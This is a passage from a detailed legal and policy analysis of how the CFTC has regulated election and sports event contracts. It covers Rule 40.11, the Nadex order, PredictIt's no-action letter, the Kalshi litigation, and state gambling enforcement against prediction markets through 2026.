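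That letter is poor evidence of what she meant in 2010, when she said the opposite. The brief's argument about jurisdiction is better, because she did assume in her speech that a sports contract could reach a federal exchange and that stopping it would be the CFTC's job. But she also clearly expected the agency to do so. As for Feinstein's test, the statute does not mention hedging or speculation. The CFTC also rightly warns that floor statements are weak evidence of what Congress intended, although in the same proposal it relies on a senator's 1974 statement to show that Congress wanted to displace state law.

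### Rule 40.11 turns "may" into "shall not"

The CFTC wrote the Special Rule into its own regulations in July 2011. The first paragraph of Rule 40.11, headed "Prohibition", provides that an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The rule dropped the statute's "may" and, for these five activities, the finding about the public interest. It also replaced the statute's single verb, "involve", with three.

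A later paragraph of the same rule sets up a 90-day review for contracts that "may involve" one of the activities, ending in an order to approve or disapprove. The agency's explanation was also ambiguous. It said the agency had "determined to prohibit" contracts based on the listed activities, but also that it would consider individual contracts case by case. When a commenter asked for a definition of gaming, the agency agreed that one would be useful and said it might write one in future, but it did not propose one until 2024.

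Many readers took the rule's first paragraph literally. FIA (2023), the futures industry's trade association, said in webinar slides that the rule "prohibits the listing of any event contract" on the five subjects. The law firm Cahill (2026) notes that the rule neither defined its categories nor specifically required the public-interest analysis in the statute, and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute. The Pechenga Band of Indians, a Californian tribe with a casino, told the CFTC in 2026 that the rule correctly carries out a ban that Congress wrote. The CFTC replies that a flat ban would exceed its powers under the statute, and that it has always treated the rule as a framework for reviewing contracts. Both of its orders under the Special Rule support this, since each includes a specific finding on the public interest.

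Whether Rule 40.11 is a flat ban or only a power to review matters most when the CFTC does nothing. Suppose an exchange self-certifies a contract on the Super Bowl. If the rule is a flat ban and gaming includes football, the certification is false, and the contract is unlawful from the first trade even if no official objects. If the rule only gives the CFTC a power to review, the contract is lawful until the commissioners find otherwise. State officials and tribes therefore had good reason to argue for the flat ban, and exchanges for the review power, until the CFTC rewrote the rule in December 2026.

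In 2011, the CFTC could have written a better rule by copying "may" from the statute and defining gaming, or by making a reasoned finding that sports contracts as a class were against the public interest. Such a finding would have faced a challenge over whether the agency may decide for a whole class in advance, but it would have left less doubt about what the agency had decided.

### The order against Nadex

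On 19 December 2011, Nadex, the exchange once called HedgeStreet, self-certified 14 contracts on the 2012 elections. Four covered whether each party would win a majority in the House and in the Senate, and ten covered leading presidential candidates. A winning contract paid $100, and no trader could hold more than 2,500 of any one contract.

The CFTC opened a 90-day review on 3 January. It said the contracts might involve gaming or unlawful activity, asked Nadex to hold off on trading, and invited public comments for 30 days (CFTC, 2012). Nadex's general counsel, McDermott (2012), responded with a letter, *90-day Review of NADEX's Proposed Political Event Derivatives Contracts*, which raised many of the issues later litigated.

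His main argument was about grammar. The Special Rule lists terrorism, assassination and war, which are all events on which somebody might write a contract. In his reading, "gaming" should also refer to the underlying event, such as a football match. If it referred to the trader's own activity, then "betting" on a hurricane or the unemployment rate would also be gaming, and the CFTC could ban every event contract on any exchange. He wrote that an election is not a game. He added that a House subcommittee had discussed the Iowa markets at its April 2010 hearing on film futures, where the committee's chairman remarked that "our democracy has managed to survive these election markets". Congress then left elections off the Special Rule's list.

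McDermott replied that the contracts did not involve unlawful activity, because electing a president breaks no law. If state bans on election betting counted, he argued, any state could use its own law to shut down a national contract on hurricanes. A New York elections commissioner had objected that the state's constitution bars people from voting in an election on which they have bet. McDermott thought a New Yorker who traded on Nadex could truthfully swear that they had not bet, because federal law distinguishes futures trading from wagering.

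He illustrated hedging with an example from a professor's comment letter. A trader expects to pay an extra $50,000 a year in tax for four years if Candidate A wins. The trader buys 2,500 contracts on Candidate A at $23 each, for $57,500. If the candidate wins, the contracts pay $250,000, a $192,500 profit that offsets most of the $200,000 in extra tax. If the candidate loses, the trader is down $57,500 but avoids the tax increase.

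On 2 April the CFTC (2012) announced an order prohibiting the contracts. The agency examined whether each contract "considered as a whole" involved a listed activity, not just whether the underlying event did. It equated gaming with gambling, and reasoned that people bet on elections, that buying one of these contracts is much like placing such a bet, and that an election is a contest. The CFTC then applied the economic purpose test because it believed Congress had meant to restore that test. It reasoned that an election's particular economic effects are unpredictable, so nobody could reasonably expect businesses to use the contracts for hedging or setting prices. The agency also found that the contracts could harm the integrity of elections.

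The point about unpredictability weakens the tax example, because Candidate A could win and then fail to get a tax increase through Congress. The trader would then collect $192,500 for a loss that never happened. But the Louisiana hurricane contract also pays out when the owner's house is untouched, so the two contracts differ only in degree. If the agency is right that the economic purpose test never blocked a future, the first contracts it blocked were options on elections, 12 years after Congress had repealed the test.

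The CFTC's June 2026 proposal states, as a preliminary view, that the 2012 order's reasoning was incorrect. Congress knew the history of the economic purpose test and did not put it in the Special Rule, and one exchange between two senators cannot add it. This is the better reading of the statute. It does not prove that the result was wrong, because the order also relied on the threat to elections, which the agency could consider without an economic purpose test. The CFTC had repeated the 2012 reasoning against Kalshi in 2023.

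The order kept election contracts off one licensed exchange. Trading continued on the Iowa markets and on Intrade, which had told the CFTC that 78 percent of its web traffic in the first half of 2008 came from the United States. FX News Group's *Nadex self-certifies Political Party Election Outcome Event Contract* (2025) reports that Nadex tried again 13 years later, with a self-certified election contract due to open from 7 November 2025. In 2012 McDermott had assured the CFTC that approving election contracts would not lead to sports contracts, because its rules effectively prohibited contracts on sporting events. By 2026 Nadex, now trading as Crypto.com, was in court against Nevada with the CFTC's support, and the agency stressed the economic importance of sporting events in its brief.

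### Lists of forbidden subjects

The best argument for a list is that some contracts are objectionable even when they are useful. An airline could sensibly hedge against a terrorist attack, so a test based only on hedging would have to allow a contract on one. Lincoln said similarly in 2010 that a contract could be against the public interest even if the event had a real economic effect. A list also leaves other subjects alone, so an exchange does not have to justify a contract on rainfall.

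By June 2026, the CFTC had used the Special Rule to ban contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times over elections, which the list does not mention. It had never issued an order against a sports contract, though this was the only kind of gambling Lincoln had named. The power to ban contracts may still have deterred some exchanges. One withdrew its football contracts in 2021, a day before the agency's deadline for deciding on them.

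Beylin thinks the CFTC should have applied his test of hedging and pricing to election contracts instead of relying on this narrow list. His test would catch the Taylor Swift contract and many election contracts without anyone having to decide whether an election is a game. But it would also give officials a great deal of discretion, and people who want to list a contract can usually find somebody who might hedge with it. Lincoln, for example, saw no real commercial purpose in a Super Bowl contract in 2010 but saw a strong one in 2026.

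A list of restricted contracts works better when its items are easy to recognise, as onions, film receipts and assassinations are. "Gaming" is not easy to recognise, and it involved by far the most money. The CFTC could have reduced the problem by defining "gaming" in 2011, though it would still have had to use its power to block contracts. An exchange can open a new contract one business day after filing it, while the CFTC has to decide to start a review, give its reasons in writing and finish within 90 days.

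## Election contracts, from research waiver to court defeat, 2014–2025

After the CFTC stopped Nadex in 2012, no licensed exchange offered Americans election contracts. In August 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked the agency's staff for much the same treatment as the Iowa markets. The staff agreed in October to let the university offer election contracts on a small scale, and it opened PredictIt.

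### The PredictIt letter

The university wanted looser limits than Iowa's, and the CFTC (2014) listed the changes in its no-action letter. Each contract could have up to 5,000 traders, and people with no link to a university could trade on politics. The university could do limited advertising. Each trader could put up to $850 into a contract instead of $500, an increase that roughly matched the rise in consumer prices since 1992. The university argued that more traders and larger stakes would make the prices more accurate and so more useful for research.

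The other conditions stayed close to Iowa's. Three professors and an administrator would run the market without pay, and fees could cover only costs. Besides political contracts, the university could list up to five contracts at a time on economic indicators, open only to students and staff of participating universities. The company Aristotle International would check traders' ages and identities.

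The staff said they were allowing contracts much like the ones the agency had banned two years earlier because the university did not claim that anybody could hedge with them, and because the market was non-profit and small. Its small size was the strongest reason. With 5,000 traders at $850 each, at most $4.25 million could go into any one contract, whereas a single Nadex trader could have held contracts paying $250,000. The staff again took no position on state law and kept the right to end the arrangement at their discretion.

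PredictIt outgrew the Iowa markets. By July 2023 traders had exchanged 47.5 million shares in its market on the 2024 Republican presidential nominee and 16.4 million in the Democratic one, according to Duncan (2023) in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*. Its contracts also covered a wider range of subjects, including the number of Ebola cases in the United States and how often Donald Trump would tweet in a given week, according to Courthouse News. The site told visitors that it operated "under permission from the CFTC", according to BNN Bloomberg's *PredictIt Betting on US Elections Nixed by American Regulators*.

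### The withdrawal and *Clarke v. CFTC*

In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. The CFTC restated the 2014 conditions and said the university had not complied with them, but did not say which ones it had broken. PredictIt had to close every position by 15 February 2023, although people were already trading on the 2024 presidential election. According to Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*, the staff had raised their complaints with the university orally. They believed that a for-profit company, Aristotle, was really running the market, and that some contracts, such as one on whether an accused lion poacher would face extradition to Zimbabwe, had nothing to do with politics or economics.

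Traders, academics and Aristotle sued in Texas, but the university did not. The district judge had not ruled after three months, so they treated the delay as a refusal and appealed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, kept PredictIt open in January 2023 and ruled 2–1 for the plaintiffs in July.

The CFTC's main defence was that the court had nothing to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, people can generally challenge only "final agency action". The agency argued that in a no-action letter, staff merely tell the recipient what they will recommend. It said the commissioners could sue PredictIt, and PredictIt could keep trading, whether or not there was a letter.

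Duncan, who wrote the majority opinion, rejected this in several steps:

1. The act counts a licence as agency action and defines "license" to include any "other form of permission". The university had asked for the letter so that it could open an unregistered market before spending heavily on it. The letter was therefore a licence, and withdrawing it was agency action.
2. The withdrawal was the agency's last word, because nobody could appeal from the staff to the commissioners.
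3. It had legal consequences. The CFTC's own regulations provide that a recipient "may rely" on a no-action letter, so the letter gave up some of the agency's freedom to act, and its withdrawal exposed PredictIt to liability.
4. Courts seldom review a decision not to prosecute, which is why outsiders generally cannot challenge an agency for issuing such a letter. These plaintiffs were challenging the way the agency had taken one back.
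5. Since the court could review the withdrawal, the agency had to justify it. One sentence was not enough after eight years in which people had relied on the letter. Nor had the staff explained why existing contracts could not run to their end.

The staff had tried to fix the problem in March 2023 with a second letter that gave reasons. Duncan gave it no weight because it came after oral argument and violated the court's January order. The letter was also defective as a licence withdrawal, because the act requires an agency to give the holder a chance to comply, and the staff had offered only a chance to object.

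The third step is the weakest. Under the regulation that lets a recipient rely on a no-action letter, the letter binds only the division that issued it. Judge James Graves stressed this in his dissent and added that he knew of no court that had treated such a letter as final action. Judge James Ho, who cast the second vote, conceded that the plaintiffs' theory conflicted with decisions of other appeals courts. He joined because the question was close enough to justify a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo until trial.

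Lee (2025) defends the court's conclusion on finality, while Brookings warns that the conclusion would greatly change the law on no-action letters at other agencies if more courts adopted it. The CFTC had similarly argued to the judges that agencies would write fewer letters if each one could lead to a full lawsuit. That is a real drawback, but the agency could easily have avoided most of the trouble. Its staff had specific complaints in 2022 and could have put them in writing and let open contracts expire.

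PredictIt survived, and in 2025 the CFTC let the university transfer it to a US non-profit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium. It allowed the new operator to pay Aristotle to run the market from day to day, although the company's role had been a reason to close PredictIt in 2023. CFTC staff also removed the limit of 5,000 traders, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

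### Polymarket, ErisX and Kalshi

Companies that wanted to make money from event contracts could not use a research letter. Polymarket opened in June 2020 without asking the CFTC for permission. It ran its contracts on a blockchain and invited the public to "bet on your beliefs" about cryptocurrency prices, Covid case counts and whether Trump would win the 2020 election. In January 2022, after offering more than 900 markets, it settled charges of running an unregistered exchange. The CFTC (2022) announced that the company would pay a $1.4 million penalty, reduced for cooperation, and wind down markets that broke the law.

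In its order, the agency classified Polymarket's contracts as swaps. This was a stronger assertion of authority than the agency's case against Intrade a decade earlier, which had left out election contracts, but no judge reviewed the classification because Polymarket settled. Polymarket also agreed to exclude American customers, though whether it had done so was still in dispute when Kalshi's case reached the appeals court in 2024.

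In December 2020 ErisX, a licensed exchange, tried to self-certify futures on the winner, the point spread and the total score of professional football games. The Supreme Court had struck down the federal limits on state sports betting in 2018, so many legal sportsbooks now existed that might want to hedge. A sportsbook that has taken $3 million in bets on the home team and $1 million on the visitors loses heavily if the home team wins. A future that pays out on a home win would offset part of that loss.

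The CFTC's *Release Number 8345-20* (2020) announced that the agency had opened a 90-day review and asked ErisX not to list the contracts during it. The staff drafted an order against the contracts, and the commissioners began voting one at a time, starting with the most junior. ErisX withdrew its filing hours before the vote would have ended.

The draft order therefore never became public. Quintenz (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts*, described it because he feared that staff would apply its reasoning in private talks with other exchanges. He said the staff had found that the contracts involved gaming, had no proven use for hedging or pricing and might promote sports gambling. He objected that the staff had treated Rule 40.11 as a flat ban on gaming contracts while also saying that some might pass a public-interest review.

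Quintenz also thought the Special Rule was unconstitutional because Congress had not told the agency when to review a contract or what "public interest" meant. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a statute on that ground. But his complaint about secrecy is convincing, since the next exchange to consider football contracts had no official reasoning to study or challenge.

His colleague Berkovitz (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Related to Review of ErisX Certification*, would have allowed sports contracts designed for hedging by businesses, including bookmakers, but he found ErisX's evidence of hedging too thin. He also objected that ErisX had excluded the general public from trading, which he thought a licensed exchange could not do. Yet restricting the market to businesses would have been an obvious way for ErisX to show that it was for hedging.

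Kalshi applied for a licence before it listed any contracts. The CFTC's *Order of Designation* covers submissions from December 2019 to September 2020, and the agency issued the licence on 3 November 2020, the day of the presidential election. Kalshi could then certify its own contracts, and it soon listed some on hurricanes, Chinese economic growth, government shutdowns and the Oscars.

### The congressional-control contracts

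On 12 June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control the House of Representatives and the Senate. A contract would pay $1 if the Speaker of the House or, for the Senate, the president pro tempore, who presides when the vice president is absent, belonged to the named party. Members of Congress, candidates, paid campaign and party staff, employees of major polling firms and their families could not trade.

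Customers had to buy at least 5,000 of these contracts at a time, so the smallest order at 50 cents each cost $2,500, about three times the most anyone could put into a PredictIt contract. Some traders could hold up to $100 million.

The CFTC opened a review on 23 June, over the dissent of two of its five commissioners, and received 1,378 comments. It banned the contracts on 22 September, with one commissioner dissenting and one abstaining. Commissioner Pham abstained because she thought the Fifth Circuit's order protecting PredictIt might also prevent action against Kalshi (*Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Political Event Contracts*, 2023).

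The ban had the odd result that PredictIt, an unlicensed market, could sell contracts on which party would control the next Congress while the licensed exchange could not, because PredictIt's 2014 letter expressly covered them. The CFTC justified this by PredictIt's small size and academic purpose, although the licensed exchange was the one it supervised every day.

The CFTC gave its reasons in *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*. The commissioners found that the contracts involved gaming and activity unlawful under state law. They also found the contracts contrary to the public interest under a form of the economic purpose test, which the agency had also used against Nadex. They reasoned that the economic effects of controlling one chamber are too diffuse to hedge, because so much can happen between an election and a new law. Kalshi pointed to research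 linking share prices to expected changes in control of Congress. That answers part of the objection, because an investor could want protection against a fall in share prices the day after an election, even if no law follows.

Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Order on Certified Derivatives*, thought the agency had no power to ban the contracts this way, though she did not endorse them. The agency could have extended the Special Rule's list by making a rule, and she accused it of rewriting the statute to cover up its failure to do so for 13 years.

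### Two readings of "involve" and "gaming"

Kalshi sued in November 2023, and the case depended on what "involve" and "gaming" mean in the Special Rule.

Kalshi argued that a contract involves whatever its underlying event involves, so a contract on the Senate involves elections and politics, neither of which is on the rule's list. The CFTC answered that Congress had used "based upon" for the underlying event and the broader word "involve" for the link to a listed activity, which suggests that the two terms mean different things. On that reading, a contract could involve gaming if buying it amounted to gaming.

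The agency equated "gaming" with gambling, as it had in 2012. It defined gambling as staking something of value on "a contest of others", such as an election, and took the phrase from the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, a federal law on online betting. It also counted buying the contract as unlawful activity, because many states ban bets on elections. The definition of gambling was an awkward choice because the federal act expressly excludes trades on CFTC-registered exchanges from its definition of a bet.

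In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Kalshi on both words. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so she had to decide for herself what Congress meant.

She started with dictionaries, several of which define gaming as playing games, or playing games for stakes. Some treat it as a synonym for gambling, but she rejected that definition because, as McDermott had argued for Nadex, it would put every event contract under review if buying one could itself be gaming. She saw no reason to borrow a definition of "bet" from a law that never uses the word "gaming". She noted that the CFTC had not looked at the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which does use the word and ties it to categories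 of games. The agency had also never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, though the awards are a contest.

Her main argument about "involve" was that the verb governs every item on the list and should mean the same thing for each. Trading a contract can never amount to war, terrorism or assassination, so a contract can involve those activities only through its subject. She found no good reason to give the verb a second meaning for gaming and unlawful activity alone.

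| Contract on… | Listed activity if only the event counts | Listed activity if trading counts too |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist attack | Terrorism | Terrorism |
| The Super Bowl | Gaming, since football is a game | Gaming, since the trader bets on a contest |
| Control of the Senate | None | Gaming, and unlawful activity where states ban election bets |
| A hurricane | None | Unlawful activity where states ban bets on any uncertain event |

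A hurricane contract was the hardest case for the CFTC. Many states define illegal gambling broadly enough to cover a stake on any uncertain event, so counting the trading itself as unlawful activity would restore the general review that Congress ended in 2000. The CFTC replied that federal law displaces state bans that would cover all event contracts, but that specific bans on election betting remain relevant. Judge Cobb found no coherent basis for that distinction.

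The CFTC's best counterargument was that Kalshi's reading meant "gaming" covered almost nothing, since people do not usually call a football game gaming. Cobb answered that the word includes playing games, so contracts on the Super Bowl or the World Series of Poker could fall within it. Counting only the underlying event is the better reading, though not an obvious one, because Congress chose a broader word than "based upon". Since the contracts involved nothing on the list, Cobb never considered whether they were good for the public.

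### The CFTC's worries about elections

Cobb set aside the ban on 6 September 2024 and published her reasons on 12 September. Kalshi opened trading that day. The CFTC (2024) complained in an emergency motion that the company had launched before the agency could ask the appeals court for a stay, an order suspending a ruling during an appeal. The contracts traded for about eight hours before the appeals court halted trading to consider the request.

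On 2 October three judges refused the stay, and the contracts went back on sale a month before the election. Millett (2024), in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, called the legal question "close and difficult" and did not decide it. To get a stay, an agency must show that irreparable harm is likely while the appeal runs, and the panel found that the CFTC had shown only that harm was possible.

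One concern was that people would vote for whichever party they had bet on. Millett answered that voters already consider their finances. The agency also had no evidence of such an effect, although election markets had existed for decades. The incentive is weak for one person, since a single vote almost never decides who controls Congress, but it would be stronger for an organised group.

The CFTC's best example was a fake poll published in July 2017 by a firm calling itself Delphi Analytica. The poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, and the price of her contract on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 and finished at 70. Millett noted that fake polls existed before these markets and that this one had almost no lasting effect, since Kid Rock never ran and Stabenow won.

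The example also shows why PredictIt's history is weak evidence about Kalshi. Someone who put the maximum $850 on Stabenow at 63 cents and sold at 70 would have made about $94, hardly enough to make faking a poll worthwhile. The same price move on a $1 million stake would yield about $111,000, though the price might have moved less in a larger market. The CFTC's staff had argued in 2014 that low limits made PredictIt safe for elections. PredictIt earned its clean record under those limits, while some traders on Kalshi could hold $100 million.

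The agency also worried about people buying contracts to make a candidate look stronger. It cited a trader who placed large bets on Mitt Romney in 2012 on an unregulated exchange, possibly to lift the campaign's morale and fundraising. Other traders noticed, and the attempt, if it was one, failed. Weeks after the ruling, a French trader bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and Trump's price there rose well above what poll-based forecasts suggested. Polymarket found no sign of manipulation, and Trump won. The trader may simply have been right, but the episode showed that one wealthy foreigner could move a price that American journalists were quoting as a probability.

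Behnam (2023), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding CFTC Order to Prohibit Kalshi Political*, raised a different objection, that the CFTC would have to become an "election cop". The agency polices fraud in the commodities behind its markets, which here would mean investigating polls and campaigns. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now*, Pham replied that the agency oversees crop futures without taking over the Department of Agriculture's work, and that the Federal Election Commission already polices campaigns. Her answer is stronger on legal responsibility than on practical work, because the CFTC would still have to find out whether a false poll was an attempt to move a price.

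Millett left the agency free to renew its request if it had better evidence, for example that campaigns were urging supporters to buy contracts, that foreigners were evading Kalshi's controls or that voters were being misled about a candidate's chances. The agency did not do so before the election. Nobody has shown that the 2024 markets changed votes or turnout, but such an effect would be difficult to detect, and Kalshi's contracts were open for only about five weeks. The known cases support the CFTC's fear that people can move prices, but give much less support to its fear that this changes elections.

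### The 2024 proposal and the dropped appeal

The CFTC had meanwhile begun the kind of rulemaking Mersinger had asked for, though not with the result she wanted. In May 2024 it proposed banning event contracts on the listed activities by category and defining gaming to include elections, sports and awards. Pham objected that the definition would create a large grey area for exchanges. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the proposal largely turned the agency's position in the Kalshi case into a rule, so Cobb's decision undermined it a month after the comment period closed. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2026.

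A better-timed rule might have fared differently. Millett pointed out that the CFTC could still make a rule declaring election contracts "similar" to the listed activities and contrary to the public interest. The agency would have had to explain what elections have in common with terrorism or gaming, but it could have relied on evidence about elections instead of the meaning of a word.

In November 2024, Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Efforts to Regulate Election Betting* noted that the election might end the Democrats' three-to-two majority on the commission. Trump made Pham acting chairman in January 2025, and in May the agency dropped the appeal before the appeals court decided what "gaming" means. Cobb's ruling stands, but it does not bind other courts.

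Kalshi had started selling sports contracts in January, while the appeal was pending. In the election case it had argued that "gaming" must refer to games, and Cobb had agreed, adding that contracts on the Super Bowl could fall within the Special Rule. The CFTC could therefore have reviewed the new contracts under the reading Kalshi had argued for.

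## Sports contracts and the states' response, 2025–2026

The CFTC opened one review of sports contracts, which did not cover Kalshi's. In late December 2024 Nadex, by then trading as Crypto.com, certified contracts on which teams would win the Super Bowl and other championships, and on which city would host a champion's celebration. In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, the agency opened a 90-day review of both kinds and asked the exchange to suspend trading. The exchange refused, and the CFTC never ruled on the contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Kalshi began selling its own sports contracts during the review.

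### Why the CFTC let them trade

The agency could not have forced a pause, but it could have banned the contracts at the end of the 90 days, because Judge Cobb's ruling on election contracts had left that option open. The procedure therefore explains why people could trade the contracts that winter, but not why they could still trade them a year later.

The better explanation is a change of leadership. Pham, the new acting chairman, had objected to the 2024 plan to ban such contracts. Law360 (2025), a legal news service, quotes her criticism of the agency's "anti-innovation policies". Michael Selig, the next chairman, withdrew the plan. By June 2026 the new leadership had opened no reviews under Rule 40.11.

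The president's family also has an interest in the industry. ThinkAdvisor's *CFTC Sues States Over Prediction Markets in Unprecedented Move* (2026) reports that Donald Trump Jr. advises both Kalshi and Polymarket, and that Trump Media & Technology Group has announced its own marketplace. Pham had taken her position before Trump returned to office, though, so the family's interest is not needed to explain the policy.

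If 90 days pass without an order, the exchange's own certification stands. The CFTC later argued in court that no state could regulate the contracts either. Under this rule and the CFTC's position, exchanges sold sports contracts in all fifty states on their own judgment.

The exchanges also did not have to make that judgment game by game. The CFTC said in its June 2026 proposal that exchanges often certify a template, a general description of a type of contract, and then use it to list many specific contracts. A single template on whether a given team will win a given game could cover a whole season. The agency thought such a filing was too general for contracts that may involve gaming, because the exchange is supposed to explain why those contracts are not contrary to the public interest.

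The Congressional Research Service counted about five new event contracts a year on licensed exchanges between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Rewriting the Rulebook* (2026) cites CFTC figures showing that the number of contracts traded rose from roughly 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. No agency could give each of those contracts a 90-day review, but sports contracts come in a few standard types, which the CFTC could have reviewed instead.

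### Growth and imitation

Customers traded more than $500 million on Kalshi's college basketball markets during the 2025 championship tournament, according to Law360. By December 2025, sports contracts had reached about $6 billion a month across 1.55 million customer accounts, according to CFTC figures reported in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed reports another $545 million in combination contracts across 145,000 accounts. The $6 billion averages about $3,900 per account, but this average is a poor guide to what a typical customer trades, because professional firms trade far more than anyone else.

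The football World Cup raised Kalshi's volume again. Volume reached $31 billion in June 2026, up 70 percent from May, and World Cup markets made up $22.4 billion of that, according to the gambling analytics firm Blask (2026).

Sports typically account for at least 80 percent of weekly volume on the platforms, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Trading on Polymarket's offshore exchange is more varied. In data up to April 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that politics made up 32 percent of its volume and cryptocurrency 20 percent, compared with 4 and 7 percent on Kalshi.

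Americans still stake less on sports contracts than with online sportsbooks. Eilers & Krejcik Gaming's *Prediction Markets. Monitor* (2026) estimates that they put $2.2 billion into sports contracts in April 2026. That was 13 percent of the combined total for prediction markets and online sportsbooks, up from 11 percent in March, and a large share for a product that had existed for 16 months.

Brokers helped Kalshi's contracts spread. Robinhood, an app on which millions of people already traded shares, agreed to list some of them. Piper Sandler, an investment bank, estimated that Robinhood's users produced 25 to 35 percent of Kalshi's volume, according to Gerlacher and Cohen. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase connected its customers to Kalshi in January 2026. By June 2026, Robinhood was moving its event-contract business to another exchange, Rothera.

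The sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel complained that prediction markets were avoiding rules that sportsbooks follow, and then opened prediction markets themselves. This makes sense for a company with licences in some states but none in Texas or California. It can keep running its sportsbook and paying betting taxes where it is licensed, and sell federally regulated event contracts elsewhere.

After its 2022 settlement, Polymarket returned to the American market by buying QCEX, a small exchange that the CFTC had already licensed, for $112 million. It then opened a US app, which handled $3.5 billion in trades in June 2026, while its offshore exchange handled $10.8 billion. Gerlacher and Cohen cite a Bloomberg report from April that the company was also asking the CFTC to let the offshore exchange back into the country.

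### What the federal label was worth

The $112 million is only a rough market price for a federal licence, because it also bought a company. When New York opened its online sports betting market in 2022, it charged each platform $25 million for a licence valid only in that state. New York also takes 51 percent of what the sportsbooks keep after paying winners.

Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi’s fight over sports betting is hurtling towards the Supreme Court* that Kalshi earned $25 million in fees from college basketball over four days. A sportsbook with the same revenue would owe nearly $13 million in tax at New York's rate. Most states charge much less, so $13 million is close to the most that the tax exemption could be worth on those fees.

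Access to states without legal online sports betting was probably worth more than the tax saving. Eilers and Krejcik estimated that about 69 percent of sports contract volume came from those states, and 43 percent from Texas and California alone. Alex Kane, who founded the exchange Sporttrade, puts the first figure closer to 50 percent.

If the higher estimate also holds for stakes, about $1.5 billion of the $2.2 billion staked in April 2026 came from places where no online sportsbook could legally have taken it, and about $0.7 billion came from states with legal online sportsbooks. If sportsbooks had taken all of that $0.7 billion in bets, kept 10 percent and paid a fifth of what they kept in tax, the states would have collected about $14 million more that month. That loss is real but small compared with the value of being able to sell sports bets to Texans. A state such as Utah, which bans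 all gambling, loses no betting tax but has lost control of its gambling policy.

The label also lowered the minimum age to 18. In a survey by the American Institute for Boys and Men and the pollster Ipsos, 7 percent of men aged 18 to 24 had used Kalshi in the past six months, compared with 3 percent of all Americans. The survey does not separate out the men in that group who were old enough to use a sportsbook.

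Many Native American tribes run casinos under agreements with their states that give them exclusive rights to certain kinds of gambling. Tribal leaders told the CFTC that nationwide sports contracts threatened those rights. Quintenz, the former commissioner and Trump's nominee for chairman, responded at a Senate hearing in June 2025 that he knew of nothing in the Commodity Exchange Act that stopped tribes from offering the same products.

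That answers whether a tribe may compete, but an exclusive right loses much of its value once anyone in the state can bet with a rival by phone. Tribes in California had not even won the right to take sports bets. In 2022, voters there rejected two proposals to legalise them, including one that tribes had backed.

The CFTC claimed to be the only regulator, so it could have written federal versions of the state rules on advertising and problem gambling. On 3 December 2026, nearly two years after the first sports contracts, it proposed limits on "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed paid promotion and trading with a credit card.

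### From letters to felony charges

State gaming regulators responded first with cease-and-desist letters alleging unlicensed sports gambling. By June 2025, Nevada, New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio, Montana and Illinois had sent them. Kalshi sued the regulators in Nevada and New Jersey in late March and in Maryland on 21 April, without waiting to see whether they would take legal action. It argued that federal law preempted state law, and the first two judges to rule let it keep trading.

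Suing first helped Kalshi commercially even if it eventually lost. Daniel Wallach, a gaming lawyer, told Roberts that the companies' goal was "to create litigation in as many circuits as possible", meaning the regions of the federal appeals courts. Each new case gave them more time to sell sports contracts. Kalshi may just have believed it was right, and the states' letters had forced it to respond. But it took in $25 million in fees in four days, so it could afford a long case even if it lost.

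Some states then sued. On 23 April 2026 Wisconsin announced civil suits against five companies. The state's attorney general, Josh Kaul, accused them of "disguising the sports betting they facilitate" as event contracts. The CFTC (2026) quoted those words when it sued Wisconsin five days later. These cases alleged illegal gambling, though state regulators were also concerned about lost tax revenue.

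Earlier in 2026, Arizona became the first state to bring criminal charges, which were misdemeanours, but a federal judge blocked the case. Utah went further in October. A federal judge had ruled in August that federal law did not stop the state from enforcing its gambling ban against Kalshi, but the company kept trading there. Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, filed a civil suit, and about a week later, on 28 October, he charged Kalshi and its co-founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara.

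Utah's charges against Kalshi are one second-degree felony for a pattern of unlawful activity, 12 third-degree felonies for promoting online gambling, and one misdemeanour (Raymond, 2026, *Utah criminally charges Kalshi with promoting illegal gambling*). The 12 counts match 12 bets a state agent placed in September on football, baseball and other sports, including a Utah Mammoth ice hockey game. The bets totalled $114, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah files 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026), or $9.50 each on average. The state only needed to show that a person in Utah could place them.

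Kalshi called the charges "a crazy overreach" and said it would stop them in court as it had in Arizona. Utah's position was stronger than Arizona's had been, because a federal judge in Utah had already rejected Kalshi's argument. By 2 November, other prediction markets had stopped trading in the state (Winslow, 2026, *Other predictive markets pull out of Utah after Kalshi criminal charges*). A company can treat a civil suit as a business expense, but the felony charges could send two named executives to jail. Wallach expects other states to bring similar cases.

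### The CFTC sues the states

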